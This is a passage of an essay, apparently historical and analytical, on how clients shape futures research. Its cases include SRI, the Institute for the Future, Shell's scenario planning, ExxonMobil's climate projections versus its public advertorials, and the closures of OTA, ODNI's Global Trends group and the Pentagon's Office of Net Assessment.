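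The team's method, designed by the former RAND analyst Russell Rhyne, was laborious. Rhyne described the world in no more than six "sectors," such as the economy, domestic politics and foreign relations, and gave each five or six possible conditions. Six sectors with five conditions each produce 5⁶, or 15,625, possible worlds, which is too many to study individually, so the analysts judged conditions in pairs. They asked, for example, whether a depression could coexist with a particular kind of government. If it couldn't, they could eliminate every world that contained that pair. This takes only 375 judgments, since there are 15 pairs of sectors and 25 combinations for each pair.

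The team joined the surviving worlds into branching sequences that ran about thirty years ahead. They drew five main histories from more than forty plausible ones. In one, economic growth continued but inequality remained. In another, trust collapsed and the authorities relied increasingly on force. In a third, a national campaign against pollution also redistributed wealth. Fosbrook finds the method convoluted and unconvincing, and Rhyne admitted that parts of it were hard to explain.

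The department, a public client, ended its funding in 1972. It wanted work on more immediate problems and considered Harman's long-range analysis unusable. This account comes from the introduction to a later book by Harman and a colleague, O. W. Markley, so the department's side is missing. The department also doubted the center's scientific approach, and it may have objected more to how the center studied the distant future than to long-range work itself.

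Private money then allowed the long-range work to continue. Harman opened a new center at SRI in 1972, and the Charles F. Kettering Foundation, which was looking for risky research with large potential effects, paid for *Changing Images of Man* (1974). The study examined what picture of human nature a better society would need. Its more than twenty contributors included the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the mythologist Joseph Campbell. The topic was even further from anything an official could use, but the foundation did not need findings it could apply in schools. A commercial publisher issued the study as a book in 1982.

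SRI already had a way to sell such ideas to companies. Its Long Range Planning Service, started in 1958, charged $4,000 a year for forty reports, consultations and use of a planning library. By 1966 it had about 400 corporate and agency subscribers, which would have brought in $1.6 million a year if all paid the full fee. In 1973 the SRI economist Arnold Mitchell used a simplified version of Harman's scheme in a report for business subscribers, *Life Ways and Life Styles*. Harman had contrasted the values of industrial society with those of a society that might replace it. Mitchell used similar contrasts to sort consumers by their values.

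Mitchell's work became the basis for VALS, short for Values, Attitudes and Lifestyles, which let advertisers group consumers by their values instead of by age or income. SRI was still studying the values Harman had studied, but now to learn what people who held them would buy. It also looked less far ahead, because an advertiser needs to know about customers today and perhaps next year. SRI had found that companies would pay for one part of the research, and it developed that part.

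Other events pushed in the same direction. Stanford cut its ties with SRI in 1970 after students protested against its military research. The oil shocks and weak economy of the 1970s turned SRI's planners toward more immediate problems, and Harman's interest in psychedelics became an embarrassment as attitudes changed. He left in the mid-1970s. SRI had already sold planning reports to companies for nine years when the education center opened, so it was not a public institute that business later took over. It is hard to say how much corporate subscribers influenced SRI, partly because, as Fosbrook notes, it has not opened its archives to scholars.

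### The Institute for the Future, report by report

The Institute for the Future (IFTF) has the most useful records. The Ford Foundation helped start it as a public-interest nonprofit. IFTF quotes founding articles that include the aim of finding social and economic problems "before they become tomorrow's critical problems." The National Science Foundation and ARPA then gave it grants, and during the 1970s it built early systems for groups of experts to hold discussions by computer.

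Much of that federal money paid for tools, so a public client did not necessarily buy studies of the future. But the grants also covered public policy, and the list of reports in Online Archive of California's *Institute for the Future* often gives the sponsor in brackets, which allows a rough comparison.

| Sponsor | Subjects of reports, 1971–1986 |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Social impact of computers, no-fault car insurance, bankruptcy reform, sharing of federal revenue |
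| Russell Sage Foundation | The future state of the union |
| Chase Manhattan | Business and society over five years, the banking environment, consumer spending and saving |
| Monsanto | Laws on bottle deposits, government control of chemical feedstocks, the future of regulation |
| Remington Arms | Hunting and gun ownership, consumer behavior |
| International Nickel | Political and social risks of investing in South Africa |
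| Jordan, Case, Taylor & McGrath and its successor firm | The markets for cough syrup and for cordials and liqueurs |

Public and private sponsors sometimes bought studies of the same broad subject, such as regulation, but judging by the titles, the studies were meant to solve different people's problems. The National Science Foundation's report on no-fault insurance assessed its effects on society, while a chemical company that orders a forecast of bottle-deposit laws presumably wants to know how the laws will affect its sales. Remington, a gunmaker, had a commercial interest in the future of gun ownership. These were reasonable questions for companies to ask, but poor people, schools and courts rarely appear in the corporate titles unless they affect a market or a cost.

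In 1973 the institute's first membership program, Project Aware, used a shared study to produce separate overviews tailored to Scott Paper, Lever Brothers and Monsanto, along with data summaries for all subscribers. Aware led to the Ten-Year Forecast, which became the institute's best-known product. A forecast with a fixed ten-year horizon suits a membership program because it looks further ahead than a company's own budget forecasts and can be reissued every year.

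The horizons in the list vary among companies. Seven reports from 1971 and early 1972 name an industry sponsor and give a horizon in their titles. One on newsprint covers thirty years, one for Chase Manhattan covers five years, and the rest cover between thirteen and fifteen. A 1985 study for Pacific Power & Light looks twenty years ahead. The client's business may explain much of this variation. Paper mills and power stations last for decades, so their owners have to think about the distant future, while a bank can change its lending within a few years. For comparison, a 1970 report on Connecticut covers thirty years. In the late 1970s, ARPA and the National Defense University bought work on climate change to the year 2000, which the institute counts among the earliest forecasts of its kind.

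The list also shows which work the institute released more widely. The institute kept a series of "special reports," mostly for particular clients, and later moved five of them into its general series, where they are marked as "formerly" special reports. Foundations paid for three, all about colleges, though an association of colleges shared the cost of one. A New Hampshire state agency paid for the fourth, and AT&T for the fifth, a survey of teleconferencing rooms. Only one of the five was therefore paid for by a company, although companies ordered most of the special reports. The sample is tiny, but this is the pattern one would expect, since a foundation usually wants people to read its study, whereas a company may not want its competitors to.

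Some corporate work reached a wider audience under another title. In June 1975 the institute finished *Future of Hunting and Firearms Possession in the United States* for Remington Arms. The next month its author, Andrew Lipinski, produced *The Future of Hunting and Gun Control*, for which the list gives no sponsor. Someone who read only the July paper might not have learned that Remington had probably paid for the research behind it.

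According to Stanford Libraries' *Institute for the Future* (2018), digital copies of the special reports are closed for 75 years. Visitors to Stanford may read the paper versions but not copy them. If the 75 years run from the date of each report, the public will be able to download Monsanto's *The Conservation-Minded World of 1990* in 2050. The report would be useful now to researchers who want to check how accurate such forecasts were.

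### The futurists and the multinational corporation

Around 1970, business lobbies began using forecasts for more than planning. The US Chamber of Commerce had created a council on future trends in 1966, and the Conference Board, a business research group, began an experimental forecast in 1968. Hagley's *Imagining the Future of Business* (2022) describes how the same futurists then appeared at conferences and cited one another's reports. Kahn spoke to the National Association of Manufacturers and predicted that companies would take over some government work. An internal association memo called Kahn's 1969 talk the event's "sleeper" hit.

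These futurists described multinational corporations unusually favorably. Roy Ash, president of Litton Industries, wrote in *The Futurist* in 1971 that such companies would be "domestic in every place, foreign in none" and might prepare the way for political unity on Earth. Carl Madden, the Chamber's chief economist, imagined a "Cosmopolitan Man" who would spread understanding through world markets. Harman, a critic of industrial society, came to agree in part. *Multinational Corporations and Post-national Thinking in the 1970s* quotes his prediction that "new forms of world corporations" would matter at least as much as national governments.

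In 1971 two Democrats in Congress, James Burke and Vance Hartke, introduced a bill to restrict some imports and raise taxes on American companies' foreign income. *Domestic in Every Place, Foreign in None* (Benke, 2024) shows that business groups and officials in the Nixon administration borrowed futurists' language to oppose it. They could now present a bill that hampered multinational companies as resistance to the future, which was a more attractive argument than a complaint about taxes. In February 1972 the administration brought about 1,500 people to a Washington conference on the industrial world of 1990, where Kahn, Harman, Ash and Madden all spoke. The bill never became law, but business would have fought it anyway, and Benke treats the futurists' rhetoric as one of several tactics used against it.

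The lobbies seem to have influenced the public picture mainly by choosing whom to invite. Nothing in Benke's account suggests that they paid Kahn or Harman to change a forecast. Nor did the speakers only flatter them. Kahn warned the manufacturers that society would expect them to care less about profit, and Harman told the Washington conference that business needed a "humanistic capitalism." But the lobbies passed on the parts that helped them. Companies could hear gloomier forecasts in private. A 1971 General Electric report forecast a decade of "uncertainty, potential turmoil, and confrontation."

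### A tournament and the company that followed it

The Good Judgment Project is a more recent comparison, because many of the same forecasters worked first for a public client and then for private ones. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events, such as a leader losing power by a certain date, and IARPA scored the estimates when the date arrived.

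The team could score forecasts only once the outcomes were known, so most questions had to resolve within about a year. Here too a public client paid for short-range forecasts, this time for a good scientific reason. The team used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives 80% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)², or 0.08, and lower is better. Nobody could have scored *The Year 2000* this way before 2000, and many of its scenarios were too vague to score even then.

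The project's researchers published their methods and results in journals, and Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described them in *Superforecasting* (2015). The team also put the questions and more than a million individual forecasts in a public data archive at Harvard, so other researchers could test their own ways of combining the forecasts. The government was less open about how the volunteers compared with its own analysts, who could read secret intelligence. The public learned of the comparison in 2013, when David Ignatius reported in his *Washington Post* column that the best volunteers did about 30% better than the analysts.

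Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, sells subscriptions to its forecasts, answers clients' own questions and trains their staff. It also runs a free website where anyone can make forecasts, and it publishes selected forecasts and summaries of its accuracy. It does not release a complete record of the questions its private clients ask or the answers they get. Clients have ordinary reasons to want this privacy, since a question about a merger or a factory can reveal their plans. Anyone can recalculate the scores from the tournament, but outsiders must rely on Good Judgment's own summaries to check its record on paid work.

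## What do companies' own foresight units study, and how much do they publish?

Royal Dutch Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, subscribed to Hudson's corporate program and also built its own foresight unit. The unit's planners didn't have to win contracts, but they had to keep senior managers interested. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers 2013) reports that the company came close to shutting the work down at least three times.

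### From six-year plans to the year 2000

Shell created its planning department, Group Planning, in 1959. In 1965 it introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system for planning cash flow. According to Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the system used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. Its forecasts showed steady growth over five years, according to Andersson, or six, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. Executives soon saw that many of their commitments ran far beyond that period and that the forecasts were often wrong even within it. They closed the system in the early 1970s.

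Also in 1965, Jimmy Davidson, who ran planning for Shell's exploration and production division, asked a company veteran named Ted Newland to start an activity called Long-Term Studies. Newland got "a little cubicle on the 18th floor" of the London office and instructions to think about the future. Nobody told him what the company wanted to learn, so he had some of the freedom that RAND's early researchers had, though his budget was much smaller.

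In 1967 Newland joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute in which Kahn looked ahead to 2000 and asked whether growth could go on forever. Shell's survey of energy that December described two worlds. In the "Belle Epoque," growth continued, raw materials stayed plentiful, poor countries remained frustrated but powerless, and multinational companies came to dominate trade. In the "World of Internal Contradictions," oil-producing countries restricted supply for political reasons, Western governments took control of energy markets, and the big oil companies declined and died as the coal companies had. Andersson writes that this second scenario led people at Shell to cultivate governments much more carefully.

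Pierre Wack became the best known of Shell's planners. Andersson places him at the 1967 exercise, while Wilkinson and Kupers write that Davidson brought him in from Shell's French company around 1971 to get top executives to pay attention. In September 1972 Wack gave a three-hour talk on six scenarios, which, according to Shell's *40 Years of Shell Scenarios*, included a possible Middle East oil crisis and a jump in prices. In a scenario from January 1973, governments responded too late to an energy shortage, prices kept rising, and the producing countries nationalized the industry.

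In October 1973, Arab producers cut off oil to Western countries that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War. The price of crude oil rose from about $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks. According to Shell's history of its scenarios, the scenarios helped the company respond faster than its competitors and gain billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or not replacing them.

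Wilkinson and Kupers found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, though its top managers had already discussed a similar crisis when the shock came. Andersson adds that BP, a competitor, had foreseen limits on supply in a 1967 study. So the scenarios probably prepared Shell's managers for the shock, but Shell wasn't the only company that could foresee it.

### Why an oil company looks so far ahead

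An oil company earns most of the income from a field long after paying for its development. Suppose a field takes five years to develop and then brings in the same income every year for twenty-five years. A six-year plan covers all the development costs but only about a tenth of the value of the income, even if the company discounts future income at 10% a year.

A country's politics can change greatly over the course of a long energy project. Shell signed its contract for Sakhalin II, two oil and gas fields off Russia's Pacific coast, in June 1994, and the project began exporting gas in 2009, according to Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*. Russia's president in 1994 wanted foreign companies to invest, but a later president wanted state control of the country's oil and gas.

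Governments also build roads and power stations that last for decades, but the ministers who order studies may leave office within four or five years. In 1972, the year the US education department gave up on Harman's thirty-year histories, Shell's executives listened to Wack talk for three hours. Some government agencies did support long forecasts, such as ARPA, which helped pay for forecasts of climate to 2000. But the contrast between governments and companies resembles one among the Institute for the Future's clients, where the owners of paper mills and power stations wanted longer forecasts than a bank did.

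Shell's planners were not independent, even though the company had long-lived investments. In the 1980s top managers largely ignored scenarios about global growth and shifts of power, partly because the scenarios contained too little about energy or Shell. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, began interviewing Shell's leaders at length about their concerns. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, held more than 100 such interviews, each lasting three or four hours. Leaders rarely rejected a scenario after that, although they sometimes asked for rewrites.

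Shell's scenarios changed again after the company reorganized in 2005. It replaced its two parent companies and committee of managing directors with a more conventional structure, with a chief executive and a focus on returns to shareholders. Wilkinson and Kupers write that the scenarios came to deal more with energy and less with social and economic issues. They also point to changes in the industry, since Shell's share of the world's oil and gas had fallen from 10% before the 1970s crises to under 2%. The new management may therefore explain only part of the narrowing.

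### A tool for managers or an answer to OPEC?

The insiders describe scenarios as a way to change how managers think. Managers tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and a forecast that extends current trends reinforces that assumption. A scenario doesn't commit anyone to a position, so executives can discuss an unwelcome possibility without defending it. The planners therefore asked whether a scenario was plausible, not how likely it was. From 1989 on, they usually wrote two scenarios, because managers given three tended to pick the middle one as the best guess.

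Wilkinson and Kupers based this account mainly on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of the work and with past and present top executives. Wilkinson had spent nearly a decade on the team, and Kupers had been a senior executive at Shell. People usually remember their own work as useful, but the two do more than celebrate it. They report the near-closures and the years when managers ignored the scenarios, and they undercut Shell's most famous success story.

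Vecchiato's study of Shell in Russia offers some evidence that company scenarios are useful. Shell's scenarios missed several major events but described the growing importance of gas and of government control. Vecchiato argues that this helped Shell's managers react faster than those at other foreign companies. The study follows one company in one country and doesn't compare it with a similar company that had no scenarios, so it's hard to tell how much the scenarios helped.

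Andersson argues that the scenarios were mainly a response to two groups that described natural resources as limited. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), formed in 1960, had begun to argue that the price of oil should reflect the fact that it would run out. The Club of Rome made a broader version of the argument in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. Either idea could justify higher prices, state control or new regulation. Andersson argues that scenarios let Shell present a future in which markets and innovation overcame the limits.

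In the planning papers, Shell's staff worked on this problem directly. In the scenarios of the early 1970s, OPEC, Western governments and environmentalists joined forces on conservation. The planners also looked for divisions inside OPEC. Saudi Arabia and Iran earned more than they could spend at home, while other members had reason to keep pumping because they needed the money for development. The planners concluded that Africa was a better place to explore than the Middle East. A 1979 paper on large industrial projects recommended involving local people early, partly to "overcome firm resistance to a project."

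Andersson's evidence is Wack's collection of papers at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Many of the papers have no date or named author, but papers written at the time are better evidence of what planners wanted than memories from decades later. They show that Shell's planners thought hard about how to handle OPEC, but offer less evidence that the scenarios persuaded anyone outside the company. Andersson relied on Shell's official history for the briefings that warned British and American officials about OPEC, because the document was not in the collection.

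Andersson also finds that the scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of markets with a chaotic one in which governments had too much power. The 1967 pair fits this description well, but some later scenarios don't. In a 1995 scenario, trust and a helpful government gave countries and companies a lasting advantage. In one of a pair from 2013, strong governments helped moderate greenhouse gas emissions, while in the other, market forces shaped the energy system and the climate changed dramatically. Andersson concentrates on the years up to 1976, where the argument is most convincing.

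The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Wilkinson and Kupers write that scenarios gave Shell access to governments and helped it win business, which is close to Andersson's point. Newland told Wilkinson and Kupers that the work was an attempt "to manipulate people into being open-minded."

### What the planners left out, and who saw the rest

Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario papers about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. The planners did study environmental protest, but as a risk to Shell's projects. It is unclear from the papers whether Shell tried to dismiss early warnings about the climate.

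In May 1988 a confidential Shell report, *The Greenhouse Effect*, suggested using scenarios to study the profound climate disturbances that burning fossil fuels could cause. It did not deny the industry's responsibility but concluded that only governments could tackle some of the issues. It also warned of "much potential for public anxiety and pressure group activity."

Because the report is not in the scenario collection, Andersson infers that Shell restricted the subject inside Group Planning. This is uncertain because the report may not have come from Group Planning. Andersson writes that it did, but the citation names a working group of Shell's Environmental Conservation Committee, whose report might never have reached the planners' files. The collection does hold other Shell papers from those years, however.

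Wilkinson and Kupers add that the scenario team's most senior client, Shell chairman Lo van Wachem, told it in the mid-1980s to start considering concerns about sustainability. By 1989 the team had a scenario called "Sustainable World," in which environmental concern limited growth in the energy business. Wilkinson and Kupers cite Shell's 1998 sustainability report, which appeared ten years after the confidential report, as one of the first acknowledgments of climate change by a major energy company.

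| When | Material | Who received it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1972 | Early oil scenarios | Shell's senior executives | Wilkinson and Kupers |
| 1973–1974 | Wack's talks on the scenarios | Shell companies in Europe and Asia, British prime minister Edward Heath, the US State Department | Shell |
| 1988 | Greenhouse report | Confidential | Andersson |
| From 1992 | Smaller versions of the global scenarios | The public, after a delay | Wilkinson and Kupers |
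| Various years | Scenarios on particular topics | State oil companies in Brunei, Kuwait, Nigeria and Oman | Wilkinson and Kupers |
| 2008 | *Scramble* and *Blueprints*, on energy to 2050 | The public | Shell |

Governments heard about the oil scenarios within about two years, when Shell wanted them to worry about OPEC, but the public waited about two decades for a regular series. Shell held back each set until it had gained a competitive advantage from using it, which is reasonable for research it paid for. But readers outside Shell saw only what the company chose to put in the smaller version it released.

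Shell normally doesn't say which of its scenarios it prefers, but in 2008 it said it preferred *Blueprints*, in which coalitions of cities, companies and others bring about earlier regulation and cleaner technology. In the alternative, *Scramble*, governments compete for fuel and put off dealing with the climate. Some of the staff wanted the company to stay neutral. The chief executive's endorsement made the publication a statement of policy as well, and gave readers reason to wonder whether the planners had deliberately made *Scramble* less attractive.

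### Selling Shell's method to other companies

In 1988 Wack, his colleague Napier Collyns and Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, created the Global Business Network, a consulting firm that taught scenario planning to leaders of the world's largest companies. Schwartz promoted a simple version of the method there. Planners choose two uncertainties, such as whether a service will be public or private and whether it will be cheap or expensive, and cross them in a matrix to get four futures. Wilkinson and Kupers write that this matrix was never central at Shell, though people often assume it came from there. It was probably easier to sell than Shell's approach, which depended on months of interviews inside a single company.

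The firm's papers presented a flattering future for the companies that paid it. In 1989 its scenarios described a global "Market World" that multinational companies could help create. By the mid-1990s it forecast that nation-states would wither and that companies would provide cultural leadership. In 1997 Schwartz told a members' meeting that consumers would replace citizens, which would remove the need for politics.

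The clients probably did not create this optimism. Andersson traces the idea that only people's capabilities limit growth partly to a note that Schwartz sent Shell's managers in 1984, four years before the firm existed. As with Kahn, companies seem to have chosen someone who was already an optimist. Much of the evidence for this optimism comes from flyers and presentations, which are usually more cheerful than private advice.

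The founders' reputations helped sell the work. Fosbrook argues that by the mid-1980s companies valued scenarios largely for the charisma of the "thought leaders" who presented them. The method also spread well beyond the firm's clients. Around 2003, a US government report estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

### ExxonMobil's forecasts and its advertisements

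ExxonMobil's work is easier to check than Shell's scenarios because its scientists put numbers and dates on their global warming forecasts, and because journalists and the company have made many of its internal documents public. Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for temperature projections. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five papers dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research. The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures recorded from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. They then repeated the comparison, adjusting for how much greenhouse gases had changed the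 planet's energy balance, so that wrong assumptions about emissions would not count against a good climate model.

A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observed trend by no more than the margin of uncertainty. Without the adjustment, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some graphs showed several projections for different levels of emissions, and counting each graph or table once gave 10 out of 12 (83%). With the adjustment, the result was 75% either way. On average, the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government models.

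A projection with a wide margin of uncertainty passes the test more easily. The researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than that assumption scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72% without the adjustment. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

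One of the projections came from a technology forecasting exercise that Exxon's Corporate Planning Department ran in 1981. It appeared in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among managers but was labeled for authorized company use only. The projection narrowly failed the accuracy test but had a skill score of 82%.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of editorials) from *The New York Times*, to find out what the public heard. One researcher classified every document by whether it accepted or doubted that climate change was real and caused by people. Both separately classified a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position about 89% of the time. They did not count doubts that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier,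 or doubts that people caused it in documents from 1995 or earlier, because such doubts were still reasonable.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Share of those that accepted human-caused climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. One from 2000, "Unsettled Science," used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because one patch of ocean cannot represent the planet. The data were real, as they are in Weatherall and colleagues' model of propaganda.

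The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for early doubts. Without that allowance, only 17% of the documents are classed as plain acceptance of human-caused warming, and 61% as a mix of acceptance and doubt. Nearly all of these documents date from before 1990, while the advertorials expressing doubt came mostly from 1997 onward. The later dates do little to excuse the advertorials, since the evidence for warming had grown stronger by then. The advertorials also contradicted scientific papers that the company's own researchers published in the same years.

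ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said its statements had matched its understanding of climate science. It has also pointed to more than 50 scientific papers by its researchers as evidence that it hid nothing. Supran and Oreskes argue that the company told newspaper readers something different from what its scientists were finding. They accept that it contributed to climate science, and they did not accuse it of suppressing research.

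ExxonMobil's strongest objection concerns the merger of Exxon and Mobil. Most of the internal documents came from Exxon, but many of the advertorials before 1999 were Mobil's, and Mobil might not have known what Exxon knew. In a comment in the same journal, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup argued that the study had conflated the two companies and covered less than 3% of the available advertorials. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that no more than 4% of the advertorials expressed any position on climate change. They had since analyzed 1,448 advertisements and reached the same conclusion.

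They also cited a 1983 Mobil report, which warned that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7°C to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. The report shows Mobil knew the theory, but not that it had done research like Exxon's. The objection doesn't apply to anything the merged company published, including "Unsettled Science."

The company's forecasting was therefore sound, and its failure was in what it told the public. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions." Nobody could know then how accurate the company's projections would prove, but its scientists had been making them for almost two decades, and independent researchers had reached similar results. The advertorials also never mentioned a risk that mattered to investors, that climate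 policy would leave oil and gas unsold in the ground. Twenty-four of the 187 documents discussed this risk, and some put figures on it.

Both sides had ties that readers should know about. Swarup's comment drew on a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University. It said she did the review at ExxonMobil's request but not that the company had paid her. Her paper disclosed the payment, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Supran and Oreskes received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard, have supported campaigns to sell off fossil fuel investments, and have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), they denied working for money and said that Oreskes had received no extra pay for the study. Their classification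 of the documents involved judgment, but they published quotations from every document to support it. Before the study appeared, ExxonMobil had told the public to read the documents "and make up your own mind," and the documents are still publicly available.

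## How do governments and donors steer policy think tanks?

Shell's managers nearly shut down their scenario team at least three times, and American officials have closed foresight offices that the government created. These closures went further than the Senate's vote against surrender studies, which ruled out one question, or the education department's decision to stop funding SRI's center, which belonged to someone else.

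### Congress and the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to tell its members what new technologies might do before they had to vote on them, and first funded it in fiscal year 1974. Committee leaders asked for studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided which ones to start. The staff spent a year or two on each study, and a panel of outside experts and interested groups commented on the drafts. The reports set out several policy options and usually recommended none. OTA published about 750 reports, on subjects such as acid rain, genetic testing and climate change.

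Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA became neutral because its clients belonged to both parties. An office that pleased only one party would have lost its funding when the majority next changed.

In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter thought a near-perfect defense was too unlikely to guide national policy. Defense Department officials demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it.

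In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to shrink the government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Its opponents called it wasteful and said that other agencies could do the same work and that its studies often arrived too late to affect a vote. Some also considered it hostile to their party. OTA's defenders answered that Congress was giving up technical advice that came from neither the president nor lobbyists.

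Some people suspected that Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in revenge for its missile defense paper. That is hard to show, since the paper was eleven years old and some Republicans, including Amo Houghton of New York, tried to save the office. OTA's neutrality may have hurt it more, because its reports were useful to both parties but gave neither much reason to fight for it.

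OTA closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so, but Congress did not approve the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that year and does some of the same work. Princeton University keeps OTA's reports online, so anyone can check them for bias.

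### The intelligence report that never appeared

Nobody outside the government can do the same for the last Global Trends report. The Strategic Futures Group wrote the reports inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The series began in 1997, with a new edition every four or five years. Each edition looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, according to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column by the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar available on QOSHE. Pillar credits earlier editions with identifying global pandemics and increased migration as possibilities. The reports were public, which is unusual for work by intelligence agencies.

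Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced a reorganization of the office, called "ODNI 2.0," on August 20, 2025 (ODNI, 2025). She eliminated the group and scrapped the 2025 report, which its staff had already drafted. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda. It said that Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis and that its agenda "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities."

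Breaking the standards of analysis would be a good reason to reject a draft, but conflicting with the president's priorities would not, because a forecast is most useful to a leader when it describes a problem the leader is not already working on. ODNI did not publish the draft or give examples of the errors, so readers can't tell which of the two complaints mattered more.

Elsewhere in the fact sheet, ODNI described three of the other offices it was cutting back as redundant and listed expected savings of $7 million to $40 million a year for four. It objected to what the Strategic Futures Group wrote, but did not call the group redundant or list a specific saving for it.

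Critics suspected that the real problem was the report's treatment of climate change. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials told *The New York Times* this treatment had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever served a political agenda. But Sullivan worked in the government that oversaw the draft, and the former officials were guessing at a motive.

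The schedule of the series did leave room for suspicion. Staff did most of the work under one president and usually released the report in the first months of the next president's term, so a new president could inherit a forecast written for a rival. But on that schedule, staff must have prepared much of the 2021 edition, which appeared under Biden, during President Trump's first term.

The same fact sheet shows a client directly shortening a time horizon. Gabbard told IARPA, which had paid for the forecasting tournament won by the Good Judgment Project, to invest in solutions to near-term problems "rather than investing in long-term concepts" that might not prove relevant.

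The group is unlikely to return soon. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) put ODNI's staff at nearly 2,000 when Gabbard took office and about 1,300 after the planned cuts. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that an acting director removed roughly 50 more people within days in June 2026. A future president who wanted the report back would need to recruit a new team and wait months for its research.

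### The Pentagon's office for the distant future

The Pentagon created the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to compare American military strength with that of rivals, above all the Soviet Union, and to look for threats and opportunities 20 to 30 years ahead. Andrew Marshall, who had worked at RAND, ran it until 2015. Most of its output was classified. It paid outside researchers for many of its studies, so it was both a foresight organization and a client of others.

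On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment closed. In a memo, he reassigned its staff, canceled its contracts and asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges."

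Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, had been investigating the office's contracts since 2019, especially those with Stefan Halper, an academic. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2020), Grassley said that the Pentagon's inspector general had found problems beyond Halper's contracts, and that the office's director, James Baker, had testified that it had completed no annual net assessments since 2007. Halper had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign, which gave Republicans another reason to care about the contracts. Still, the office owes an explanation for why it stopped producing the assessments it was named after, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the work it did instead.

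The Office of Net Assessment cost $10 million to $20 million a year, at most about 0.002% of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget, according to a *New York Times* report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Former staff and outside analysts worried more about the Pentagon's time horizon than about the money. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at the office, called for an urgent review of the decision to close it in an article for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, warned that the closure would turn the Pentagon toward short-term priorities and help China.

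That pressure began before the Trump administration. Ashton Carter, who wrote the missile defense paper, was secretary of defense by 2015, and *The Washington Post* reported that his choice of Baker reflected an interest in near-term threats as well as long-term studies.

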